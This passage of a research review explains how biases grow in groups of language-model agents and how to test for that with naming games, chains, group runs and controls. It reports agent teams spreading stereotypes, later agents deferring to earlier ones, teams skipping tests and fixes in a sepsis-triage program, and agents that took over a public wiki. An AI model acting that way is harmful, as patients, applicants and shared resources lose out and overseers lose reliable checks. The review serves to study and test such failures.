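Predicting a group's behaviour from tests on one agent works best when there are few options, memories are short, the agents are identical and the network is known. If two players each choose from *n* words, each remembered round has *n*² possible forms, so a memory of up to *H* rounds allows 1 + *n*² + *n*⁴ + … + *n*²ᴴ histories.

| Words | Rounds remembered | Possible histories |
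|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 10 | about 1.4 million |
| 10 | 5 | about 10 billion |

Most of these histories would rarely occur, so a tester could start with the likely ones. Treating similar histories as equivalent would save more work, but it could hide the small differences that produce a collective bias. In the letter game, much of the early lean towards M came from how the model responded to a single pair of mirror-image histories.

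Predicting the behaviour of a group of identical agents requires only one response function, while a mixed group requires one for each model. It may also be hard to tell in advance which model will have the most influence. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play the naming game together, the stronger model's choice prevails. It leaves open whether a test outside the group could measure that influence.

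The tester must also know who interacts with whom, since the network can change which word the group settles on, as Passaro and colleagues found with GPT-4o. They could reasonably use the same stored responses on every network, because a player in the naming game sees only the record of its own paired games. Baumann and Starnini's agents could see how many contacts they had, so the researchers needed a separate measurement for each number of contacts.

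Their full set of measurements took about two million queries per post. If the tester cares about only one network, running the group directly takes far fewer. Agents on the network in the table have about six contacts on average and get at most one chance to share for each contact that shares, so a run needs at most about 6,000 queries, not counting repeats after unclear answers. Two million queries would be enough for more than 300 runs. Measuring one agent is worthwhile when the tester wants to compare many networks or starting conditions, because each new prediction needs no further queries if it stays within the range of contacts already measured.

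### Where there are too many histories

Agents that write freely to one another have far more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word messages, before counting different histories of messages. Nobody can test them all, so a tester has to decide in advance which features matter. In the experiments above, the number of contacts, the format of a statistic and the presence of several agreeing neighbours all mattered, and a tester could easily have left out any of them.

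El and colleagues reduced each free-text message to the side it supported. Their formula predicts an agent's next opinion from its neighbours' opinions, its friendly or hostile ties, and its assigned character. On questions not used to fit it, the formula had a balanced accuracy of 75 to 86%, compared with 50% for always predicting no change. When it predicted all eight rounds from only the first opinions, it scored 61 to 77%. It also estimated how common each type of group outcome would be, usually to within about five percentage points. But the researchers fitted the formula to records of groups, so these are not predictions from tests on one agent.

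An agent with a longer memory has more possible histories to test, and invented histories may not be good substitutes for real ones. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models can recognise when a tester has inserted earlier replies in their name, and that models may return to their usual answer whether or not they recognise the insertion. The letter game avoids this problem because agents receive their history as a written record in the prompt, in the same form during the test and the game.

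Small differences in histories can also strongly affect more natural choices. In Magistrali and Shani's *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), an isolated agent was almost equally likely to dismiss either of two borderline security alerts, with probabilities that differed by 0.04. In groups of 12, the difference was 0.28, and the alert that the isolated agent was less likely to dismiss became the one more likely to be dismissed.

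Tools add information from outside the conversation. An agent may search the web, run a program or edit a file that another agent later reads, so a tester would have to predict the contents of those files and pages as well as the agents' messages. If each action changes which actions are possible next, the number of possible situations grows with every step of the task.

The response function is no longer fixed when models learn from each other's output. A model trained on its predecessor's output can respond differently to the same prompt, so a tester has to measure it again. The tester cannot do this until someone has generated the data and trained the new model, which means running the training chain.

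## Do these biases appear in realistic tasks?

These biases sometimes appear in realistic tasks, but the evidence is less clear than in word games. In tasks such as lending, medical triage and scheduling, groups of agents often behave differently from a single agent, and a single-agent test can miss the difference. The cause is usually something like conflicting instructions or the lack of anyone in charge, rather than a shared preference that grows through interaction. The best evidence of a growing preference comes from questions about stereotypes, though some models show no effect on those questions.

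### Stereotypes in discussion

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four agents on three sets of questions about stereotypes, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The right answer is always "unknown", and the other two options each express a stereotype. The agents first answered separately. They then read one another's answers and reasons, and could revise their own over up to four rounds.

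The researchers told each agent in some conversations to represent one of the two social groups in the question, and gave agents in the others no identity. They also told the agents to cooperate, debate or compete. The table shows the percentage of BBQ conversations in which no agent ended with a stereotyped answer.

| Model and identity | One agent | Cooperating | Debating | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
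| GPT-4.1-mini, none | 93.1 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, rival groups | 86.4 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 66.0 | 59.6 | 64.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rival groups | 49.9 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 47.8 | 39.4 | 43.3 | 38.6 |

The scoring puts groups at a disadvantage because a group has four chances to fail and a single agent has one. If four copies of GPT-4.1-mini each avoided stereotypes 93.1% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would avoid them only 75% of the time, even without discussion. Copies probably fail on many of the same questions, so the true figure should be between 75% and 93%. The small drops for Llama and Qwen could therefore come from the scoring alone, and discussion may even have corrected some of GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes.

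Three other measures avoid this problem by following the same agents over time. Emergence is the share of conversations in which the first stereotype appears in a given round. Propagation is the share of eligible agents that switch to a stereotype that has already appeared. Amplification is the number of stereotyped answers in a round divided by the number before discussion. If 6 answers were stereotyped before discussion and 15 after a round, amplification would be 2.5.

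Emergence was as high as 70%, and propagation as high as over 80%. Among agents representing rival groups on BBQ, the amplification ratio exceeded 2 for one of OpenAI's smaller models when the agents cooperated or debated, and exceeded 3 for Qwen when they competed. These ratios show that the agents became more biased after talking, though a ratio can look dramatic when few answers are stereotyped to begin with. Most of the spread happened in the first round of discussion.

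Part of that increase comes from the instructions, because an agent told to represent one group and compete with another has a reason to defend its own side, whatever the model's own tendencies. The results for agents without identities are better evidence about the model itself, and they changed much less. The bias also appeared in every model here when tested as a single agent, so at worst the single-agent test understated it.

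Limiting what agents read seems to reduce stereotyping. In groups of five cooperating copies of Llama-3.1-70B with rival identities, 70.7% of conversations ended without stereotypes when every agent read all the others, compared with 83.9% when the agents formed a chain. Both arrangements had five agents, so the scoring problem does not explain the difference.

### Choosing between people

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested something closer to a choice between equivalent options. They adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test for discrimination, so that a model had to compare three people who differed in age, gender and race, for example to decide who should get priority for an organ transplant. Four copies of a model answered in turn. Each copy read the reasoning of all the earlier ones and gave a probability for each person.

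The probabilities became more uneven along the chain in all eight models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that rises by half when probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% shift to 70%, 20% and 10%. The coefficient still rose when the agents had different professions or more complex networks, and it rose faster when a neutral, factual text was added to the discussion.

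The Gini coefficient treats any departure from equal probabilities as bias. It would rise even if the chain became more confident without developing a consistent preference, for example by favouring a young woman in one scenario and an old man in the next. Li and colleagues report that the systems tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. A strengthened prior is therefore the most plausible explanation, but the rising Gini coefficient does not establish it.

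The cause is similarly uncertain in political debates. For *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues ran over 2,500 simulated debates on five contentious topics. They found that agents instructed to be centrist adopted particular stances over time, which they attribute to conformity. A shared prior may also have contributed, and starting the groups from different opinions would help to test this.

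### Who speaks first

Changing only the order in which agents speak can change their decision. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh et al., 2026) tested this on 5,760 synthetic loan applications covering every combination of a few traits, such as credit score, income, age and visa status. Four copies of a model acted as a compliance officer, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. They took turns assessing each application after reading the earlier assessments, and the last agent made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders.

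With a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the approval rate differed by 59 percentage points between the strictest and most lenient orders. The paper also reports that approval rates for small models ranged from 67% to above 95%, a gap of at most 33 points. These figures cannot both describe the same runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though either gap would matter a great deal to an applicant. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

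This is an order effect, which can occur without a shared preference. The four agents had deliberately different instructions, and swapping the positions of agents with identical instructions would have changed nothing. Testing each role alone could show that the risk manager is strict, but not how much it would influence the other agents.

Bajaj and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the arrangement of agents matters more than the model. They report a smaller gap between orders in larger models (14 points in one passage and at least 21 in another), even though they say that larger models make the problem worse.

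The choice of model also mattered when the agents' arrangement stayed the same. In another set-up, the four agents assessed each application separately and a fifth combined their views as judge. Llama-3.2-3B approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores, and Llama-3.1-70B approved 75%. That 20-point difference is about as large as the effect of reordering the Llama-3.1-70B agents.

The paper's point about deference is stronger. Agents based on the larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time. Four competent agents might agree without deferring to one another, but the approval rate also changed by 14 points with the order, so the verdict changed on at least 14% of applications. If the agents nearly always agreed, the later ones must have followed the earlier ones in those cases.

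### Cooperation across generations

The tasks studied so far take minutes. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies how agents pass strategies down through generations, as a simplified model of companies replacing their AI agents over time.

Twelve agents played a donor game. In each round, one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

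Cooperation grew in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little in groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined in groups of GPT-4o. It took hold in three of the five Claude runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses when initial giving falls below a threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, but the pattern resembles the tipping points in groups that start with a majority.

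The results could have two causes. Generous agents may have survived more often (selection), or Claude may have made strategies more generous each time it rewrote them (a prior strengthened by transmission). Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out the second.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, separated the effects of selection and rewriting in a different task. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. In two of the markets, an agent that went bankrupt was replaced by one with a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions. In a third, neutral market, the researchers removed agents at random, so any consistent change had to come from the rewriting.

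| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for the length of the output | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% |

The rise in the neutral market suggests that Claude tends to rewrite instructions in ways that encourage more careful work, but with only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12 after correcting for multiple tests). Selection clearly mattered, since charging for output lowered accuracy even though wrong answers cost nothing. The agents did not talk to one another or know the payment rules, so asking one of them about its goals would not have revealed how the population would change.

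Nobody appears to have repeated the donor game on newer models. The nearest substitute is *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), which uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and successful strategies spread through simulated populations of 12. When the three types started equally common, the cooperative type won more often than either of the others in ten of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

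GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game. Either the newer model or the different game could explain the change. Larger populations may also behave worse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026) found that when agents copied successful strategies in three other games, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and worse off.

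### When nobody owns the whole task

A team can behave less safely than its members would alone because each member leaves problems to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in five Claude models by comparing one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to sacrifice one goal.

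Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents recommending news articles had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model with a small gap on one task could therefore have a much larger gap on the other.

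The researchers used another model to read the records of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the difference, and they explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7.

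An experiment supports the explanation for the sepsis result. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system closed most of the gap in several models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager made this remedy more reliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

This can happen without a preference spreading from agent to agent. In the basic team, the programmers could not message one another. The manager had divided the work into eight parts, and each programmer worked only on its own. Testing one agent on the whole task misses the problem because that agent has no one to leave work to. A test of one programmer on its own part could also miss it, since that part may work correctly.

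### Several users and one resource

Agents that work for different people face another problem, because their users may want the same thing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, three of which appear in the table. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible value, and the third gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

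| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Booking urgent appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

The agents in these teams could communicate. In the fourth setting, which included group food orders, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. An agent often placed the order before reading the message containing the request.

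The users' goals conflict here, whereas the programmers in the sepsis task all worked towards the same goals. An agent can serve its own user faithfully and still leave the group worse off, such as by spending the shared budget on a job that matters less than someone else's. Testing that agent alone removes the rivals, so it never has to decide whether to give way. The coordinator avoids this conflict and also sees every user's request, so part of the gap comes from information the agents lack.

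The two mechanisms can also occur together. In the budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, which suggests no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

Copies of one model can also hinder each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, A and B, and the group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If each copy picks A 72% of the time, the group will complete about 7.4 jobs on average when the copies choose independently, but only about 4.9 when they all make the same choice each time.

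A single-agent test would give 72% in both cases. In the experiment, for two models, groups of nine agents did much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar problem on simulated roads, where agents with the same traffic warning reacted in the same way and kept avoiding the emptier road. A shared tendency harms these groups even if interaction doesn't strengthen it.

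### When groups reduce bias or error

Combining several opinions can correct mistakes. If five copies each make an unrelated error 20% of the time, a majority vote will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But majority voting also strengthens the copies' preference between equally good options. If each copy prefers one option 60% of the time, that option will win about 68% of votes. A system can therefore become both more accurate and more biased, as the human networks that judged coloured dots did.

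Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, provide evidence in both directions. They had agents predict which of 395 students would fail mathematics, and secretly told some agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured how much this lowered the predicted failure rate for female students and raised it for male students. The table shows the sum of the two changes in percentage points.

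| Model | One agent | Two agents | Larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0 | 16.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 29.6 | 22.6 | 14.3 |

Every agent in the table had the biased instruction. In the two-agent version, one agent summarised patterns in the data and the other made the prediction. The larger system added a conventional statistical program and a third agent, which settled any disagreement between the program and the predicting agent.

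Wu and colleagues emphasise amplification because biasing both agents usually had more effect than biasing one. But in three of the five models, the two-agent version was less biased than a single biased agent working alone, and in four, the larger system was less biased than the single agent. Some of these differences are within the margin of error. When only the predicting agent was biased, adding the program and the third agent cut the average effect by 74%. The bias came from an instruction, so the experiment shows how a system handles a biased member, but not whether the system strengthens a model's own prior.

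Okawa found that different models can also offset one another's biases when they debate. In other cases, better instructions can be enough. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents in the clinic not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to finish each booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 teams and 92% for Sonnet 5 teams, both higher than the coordinators achieved with the original instructions.

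The failures may also look more common than they are. Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks in which earlier research had already found a gap between teams and single agents, and Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios to make users compete. Both choices make sense for studying causes, but the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary teams fail.

### Systems in use

Very little public data exists on collective bias in deployed systems, but agents do share resources outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Anthropic's Claude Code would write more than 20% of public changes to code on GitHub by the end of 2026. They note that several people's agents can already add items to the same DoorDash order. They also cite incidents in which groups of agents caused harm, including one in which agents took over a public wiki.

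Such incidents show that groups of agents can cause serious trouble, but they don't show that interaction strengthened a preference. This is hard to check because a deployed system rarely handles the same case repeatedly from a fresh start, and its operator has little reason to run a second version in which the agents don't interact.

Realistic experiments also take a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues normally ran each scenario 20 times, and a single pass through 74 of their scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens. In the letter game, each player answers with only one letter, which helps explain why the most precise measurements of collective bias still come from games.

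## What would a test for amplified biases look like?

A good test programme would start with one agent and a few chosen histories, and finish with many runs of the whole group. The early steps take hundreds of calls to the model and the later ones hundreds of thousands, so a tester can use the early results to decide which later steps are worth running. Each step can miss a kind of bias that another would reveal.

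| Test | Calls to the model | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, mirror-image histories | 800 | unequal responses to equivalent options | which option a group will choose |
| Chain, opposed starting texts | 2,000 | drift that builds up over many steps | effects of majorities and two-way contact |
| Group, even start | 140,000 per group size | biases that interaction strengthens, creates or reverses | outcomes that need a starting majority |
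| Group, uneven start | 140,000 per starting split | disfavoured options that persist | effects of who talks to whom |
| Other networks, speaking orders or mixtures of models | 140,000 or more for each | biases that depend on the arrangement | arrangements nobody tried |

These figures assume eight histories with 100 answers each, 100 chains of 20 steps, and 194 runs of a 24-agent game like the letter game. The figures would be much higher for longer tasks.

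### One agent with chosen histories

An agent treats two letters alike if exchanging them throughout its history simply exchanges its answers. Let *q*(*h*) be the probability that it picks M after history *h*, and let *h*′ be the same history with every M and Q exchanged. For an even-handed agent, *q*(*h*) + *q*(*h*′) = 1, so a tester can measure the asymmetry as

*a*(*h*) = *q*(*h*) + *q*(*h*′) − 1.

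With an empty memory, *h* and *h*′ are the same, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's asymmetry is only 0.016. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that after two mismatches, the model picked M 84.8% of the time with one history and 54.9% with its mirror image, an asymmetry of 0.397.

About 22 answers to each of those two histories would be enough to detect a difference that large four times out of five, whereas 10,000 answers to the empty history revealed no bias. A tester won't know in advance which histories matter, but can start with the ones agents will meet most often. With 100 answers to each history, the test would usually detect an asymmetry of 0.2 or more.

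If the provider reveals the model's token probabilities, the tester can read *q* for every history of up to five rounds. That takes 1,365 prompts for each order of the two options, or 2,730 for both. The tester can then simulate as many groups as needed without calling the model again. Without those probabilities, collecting 200 answers to each history would take 273,000 calls, about twice as many as running the 24-agent groups. The method also works only when histories are short and the model chooses from a short list.

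Simulations need checking against live groups. Flint and colleagues did this for three combinations of model and word pair, with 50 live runs at each group size for two of them and 20 for the third. The simulated and live results agreed closely, but the margin of error for a near-even split is about 14 percentage points with 50 runs and 22 with 20. It is therefore easier to confirm a strong favourite with these checks than to rule out a moderate error in the simulation.

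Without a simulation, mirror-image histories are only a screening test. The asymmetries may favor different options after different histories, and the largest may appear after a history that rarely occurs. Even if eight histories show no asymmetry, the others remain untested.

### A chain with opposed starting texts

When agents write freely, nobody can list all their possible histories, but running a chain of copies will produce some of them. The tester writes a text that recommends one of two equally good options, then makes a second version by swapping the options' names. The tester starts 50 chains from each version and passes each text through 20 copies.

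Suppose 90% of the chains that started by recommending A still favour A at the end, and 30% of those that started with B have switched to A. The average is 60%, which is 10 points above an even split, so the chains tilt towards A. The 60-point difference shows how much influence the starting text still has. With only the first set of chains, the tester couldn't tell whether the 90% came from a preference for A or from faithful copying. The margin of error on the tilt is about eight points, so this test would miss a small tilt.

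The copies should have the same instructions as the agents in the planned system, because an instruction to preserve every detail would suppress drift that a looser one allows. The tester should also score intermediate steps. In the telephone game, the model that looked less toxic after one step was more toxic after nine.

A group of interacting copies may still develop a bias even if a chain of copies shows none. In a chain, each copy has only one source and cannot influence it in return. In the Bayesian models, even learners who sample a hypothesis from their posterior can amplify a weak preference once they have several teachers.

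### Groups that start evenly divided

The next step is to run the real group from a state that favours neither option, record the winner, and repeat. Agents with memory start with that memory empty, while agents that read a list of opinions start with the group split evenly between the two options.

The test should cover the planned group size and at least one smaller and one larger size, because some reversals, such as Llama 3.1's from "straight" to "gay", appear only above a certain size. Some systems are much larger than the usual 24 copies. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

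If 1,000 agents took 15 rounds to agree, each run would need 30,000 calls, and 194 runs would need almost six million. Large groups may need fewer runs, though. If the favourite wins every time, 20 runs would be enough to show it.

The tester should decide beforehand when a run ends. In large groups, runs that finish on the less favoured word tend to take longer, so stopping every run at round 15 and discarding the undecided ones would exaggerate the favoured word's advantage. It is better to set a generous limit and report undecided runs as a separate outcome.

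### Groups that start with a majority

Starting a group evenly split between options cannot show whether it would stay on an option it normally rejects. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested groups of 50 agents from seven different starting splits, with 25 runs for each split. This is a reasonable template for testing agents without memory.

Agents with memory also need a history that matches the starting majority. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then added agents that always used the other. The share of such agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned Q for M without any added agents. Their preference for M can therefore decide the outcome from an even start and also undo an established agreement,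 which a test using only even starts would not have shown.

A tester can gradually change the pressure on one group instead of testing many separate starts. *Conformity* began with 30 stubborn agents supporting one opinion alongside 50 ordinary agents. It removed the stubborn agents in steps, added up to 30 who supported the other opinion, then reversed the process. In the case it illustrates, the group held different opinions at the same level of pressure, depending on the direction of the change, which indicates two lasting states.

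Each step of such a sweep starts from the state the previous step produced, so 20 steps do not give 20 independent results, and the tester has to repeat the entire sweep. A group that changes slowly may also lag behind the pressure even when it has only one lasting state. Repeating the sweep more slowly would help to distinguish this lag from the effect of having more than one lasting state.

### Networks, speaking order and mixtures

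There are too many possible arrangements to test them all, so it makes sense to start with the planned one and then try a few changes. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, the network rarely changed the usual winner. But the two reversals they found were nearly complete in large groups, so if a system has a fixed network, the tester should use it.

The network had a bigger effect on how easily a minority could overturn an agreement. On the network where the number of contacts varied most between agents, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% if they had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. A test that only places committed agents at random could therefore make the group look much more stable than it is.

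Groups in sparse networks may also take much longer to agree, which can make testing more expensive. Adding a few contacts removes most of the delay. Groups of QwQ-32B took up to 12 times as long as fully mixed groups when each model had four neighbours, but at most 1.8 times as long when each had 16.

If agents can see how many contacts they have, a network where everyone has the same number is a poor substitute for one where the numbers vary. Baumann and Starnini calculated the error in a post's predicted reach when these differences are ignored. They kept the average at seven contacts. The error was zero when everyone had exactly seven, and its average rose to between 17 and 30 percentage points as the numbers became more unequal.

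Four agents can speak in 24 different orders, and eight can speak in 40,320. A tester can instead rotate the agents so that each takes every position once, which needs only eight orders for eight agents. Rotation balances their positions but not who speaks immediately after whom, so some random orders are also useful.

The order of the material that agents read can matter just as much. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents chose from a feed of 48 items. The agents picked almost entirely from the first few positions, and signs of popularity affected their choices only among those items. If a planned system ranks messages, the test should rank them too, but vary which ones come first.

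Pierucci and colleagues recommend varying the rules of interaction under controlled conditions. For example, if a bias disappears when agents can no longer see one another's scores, seeing the scores probably helps cause it. Changing one rule at a time makes the results easier to interpret, but it can miss a bias that appears only when two rules are combined.

For a mixed system, the tester should run groups of each model separately before running the planned mixture. Comparing the results shows whether the models' biases offset one another or one model dominates. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of models that assess political discourse together, recommends mixed groups for such tasks. Its mixed groups reached agreement more often and were less affected by their peers' identities. But more agreement may not be an advantage if the task depends on independent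 opinions.

### Controls for names, order and wording

A group may favour a proposal because of its content, its label or its place in the list. Testing both label assignments in both orders gives four versions of the test, which can separate these causes. Suppose one of two proposals wins 80% of runs when its label is "A" and 40% when its label is "B". Its average is 60%, so its content adds 10 points to the 50% expected by chance, and the label "A" adds another 20.

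In the letter game, the label is the option, so swapping labels cannot remove the preference. Shuffling the order is still useful, and trying other pairs of letters shows whether the result is specific to Q and M.

The tester should report the results for each swapped version separately before averaging them. De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in half of the runs of three small models, expecting the results to be mirror images. They roughly were for two models, but groups of Mistral 7B agreed almost completely in one version and only partly in the other, so averaging would have left some of the bias in place.

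The names of agents and models need similar care. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* found that hiding identities in only one part of the process concealed the effect of identity, because opposing influences cancelled out. *Conformity* used random names, which are a good control for studying conformity, but a system whose agents have permanent names also needs to be tested with those names.

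An instruction that seems neutral can still favour one answer. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), in which a listener accepts or rejects a proposed word, warns that any choice of wording can bias the listener. It is therefore better to test several versions of the prompt than one, and the tester should report the results for each.

### What would happen without a shared preference?

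The simplest baseline is chance. If agents are neutral and start evenly divided, each of two options should win half the runs, and each of ten should win a tenth. Tanaka recommends using this random drift as the baseline for detecting a systematic preference, because even neutral agents can reach full agreement.

With an uneven start, a neutral group would not produce an even split of winners, because its members may follow the majority. If the tester has stored the agent's responses, a neutral version of the same agent can provide the baseline:

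*q*₀(*h*) = ½[*q*(*h*) + 1 − *q*(*h*′)].

Averaging each response with its mirror image, with M and Q swapped, produces a neutral agent. For the two histories with double mismatches, this replaces the 84.8% and 54.9% chances of picking M with 65% and 35%. The neutral agent keeps the model's general tendency to switch or repeat but has no preference between letters. If the real group abandons a starting majority for Q more often than the neutral group does, the preference for M is responsible.

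Another control has the same number of copies answer separately and pools their answers by the rule the group would use, which shows how much agreement comes from similarity alone. In a secondhand account of Anthropic's research, the website Hyrax reports that 18 of 30 agents building a game gave a branch of their code exactly the same name without coordinating. Someone who saw only the final names might have assumed that the agents copied one another. De Nobili argues that if a shared bias dominates, agreement among many copies is no stronger evidence than one copy's repeated answers.

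Copies that answer alone also lack any history, so comparing them with a group mixes the effect of having a history with the effect of feedback. A control with scripted partners can separate the two. Each agent plays the usual 30 or so games, but its partners pick M and Q at random, whatever the agent does. If the agent still comes to prefer M, exposure to a mixed history is enough to produce a preference. If the preference is stronger in the real group, the difference comes from the agents influencing one another.

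Questions that measure the agents' opinions must not influence the experiment. Tanaka asked the agents for extra answers during the games but kept those answers out of their memories, because frequent questions could otherwise have changed the result.

### Testing in the planned format

A word game can reveal how interaction amplifies a bias, but a developer also needs to test with the prompts, memory, tools and temperature that the finished system will use. In Itkin's tests, GPT-4o responded differently to narrow majorities when it was given an exact count of opinions, so a test that includes a count could give misleading results for a system whose agents see only a long list of opinions.

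The question must also be able to reveal a preference. Li and colleagues note that most models answer "yes" when asked whether a patient should get priority for an organ transplant, whatever the patient's age, gender or race. Asking about one patient at a time would therefore make the models look even-handed. Li and colleagues' three-way comparisons avoid this problem and suit a system that ranks people. A system that approves each person separately needs a test with borderline cases.

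A company may change the model it offers under a given name during the test. The tester can fix the model version where possible and alternate between group runs and control runs. If all the controls came first, a change in the model could look like an effect of interaction.

### Why the run is the unit

Messages within a group influence one another, so they are not independent evidence of a bias. In the letter game, for example, groups of Llama-3-70B-Instruct settled on F rather than J in 24 of 40 runs, a split that chance could easily produce.

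Suppose someone counts the agents' final choices instead. The 40 groups contain 960 agents, of which 576 end on F. A test that treated these choices as independent would give such an uneven result less than a one-in-a-billion probability of happening by chance. The percentage is still 60%, but the test counts each group's decision 24 times. Counting messages or adding agents to each group would make this mistake worse. Only more runs provide more evidence about which letter usually wins.

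A similar problem arises when a tester wants to generalise beyond the test's questions. El and colleagues ran 9,600 groups using four models, 60 questions, ten networks and four repeats of each combination. A third of the groups discussed political statements, but only 20 different ones. Those 3,200 groups provide a lot of information about the 20 statements and much less about politics in general.

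### How many runs, and at what cost?

To compare a favourite's share of wins, *p*, with an even split, the approximate number of runs is

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)².

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Each run of the game with 24 agents takes 720 calls, because it has 15 rounds of 24 pairings and each pairing takes two calls.

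| Favourite's true share of wins | Runs needed | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 564,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 140,000 |
| 70% | 47 | 34,000 |
| 80% | 20 | 14,000 |

If one option wins 60% of the time, a tester with 40 runs would detect the bias only about one time in five. A result such as 24 wins out of 40 is therefore weak evidence for or against a bias.

Testing many pairs of options creates the opposite risk. If eleven pairs have no bias at all, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43% when each test uses the 5% limit. Dividing that limit by eleven brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed to detect a 60% favourite from 194 to about 335 for each pair. The tester can save runs by doing 20 per pair first, then testing only the most suspicious pairs with new runs. The tester shouldn't add the first 20 to the new total, because those runs determined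 which pairs were tested again.

Showing that a group has little or no bias takes more runs than detecting a strong bias. Even if the wins were split exactly evenly, the tester would need about 385 runs to bring the margin of error down to five percentage points.

### What to report

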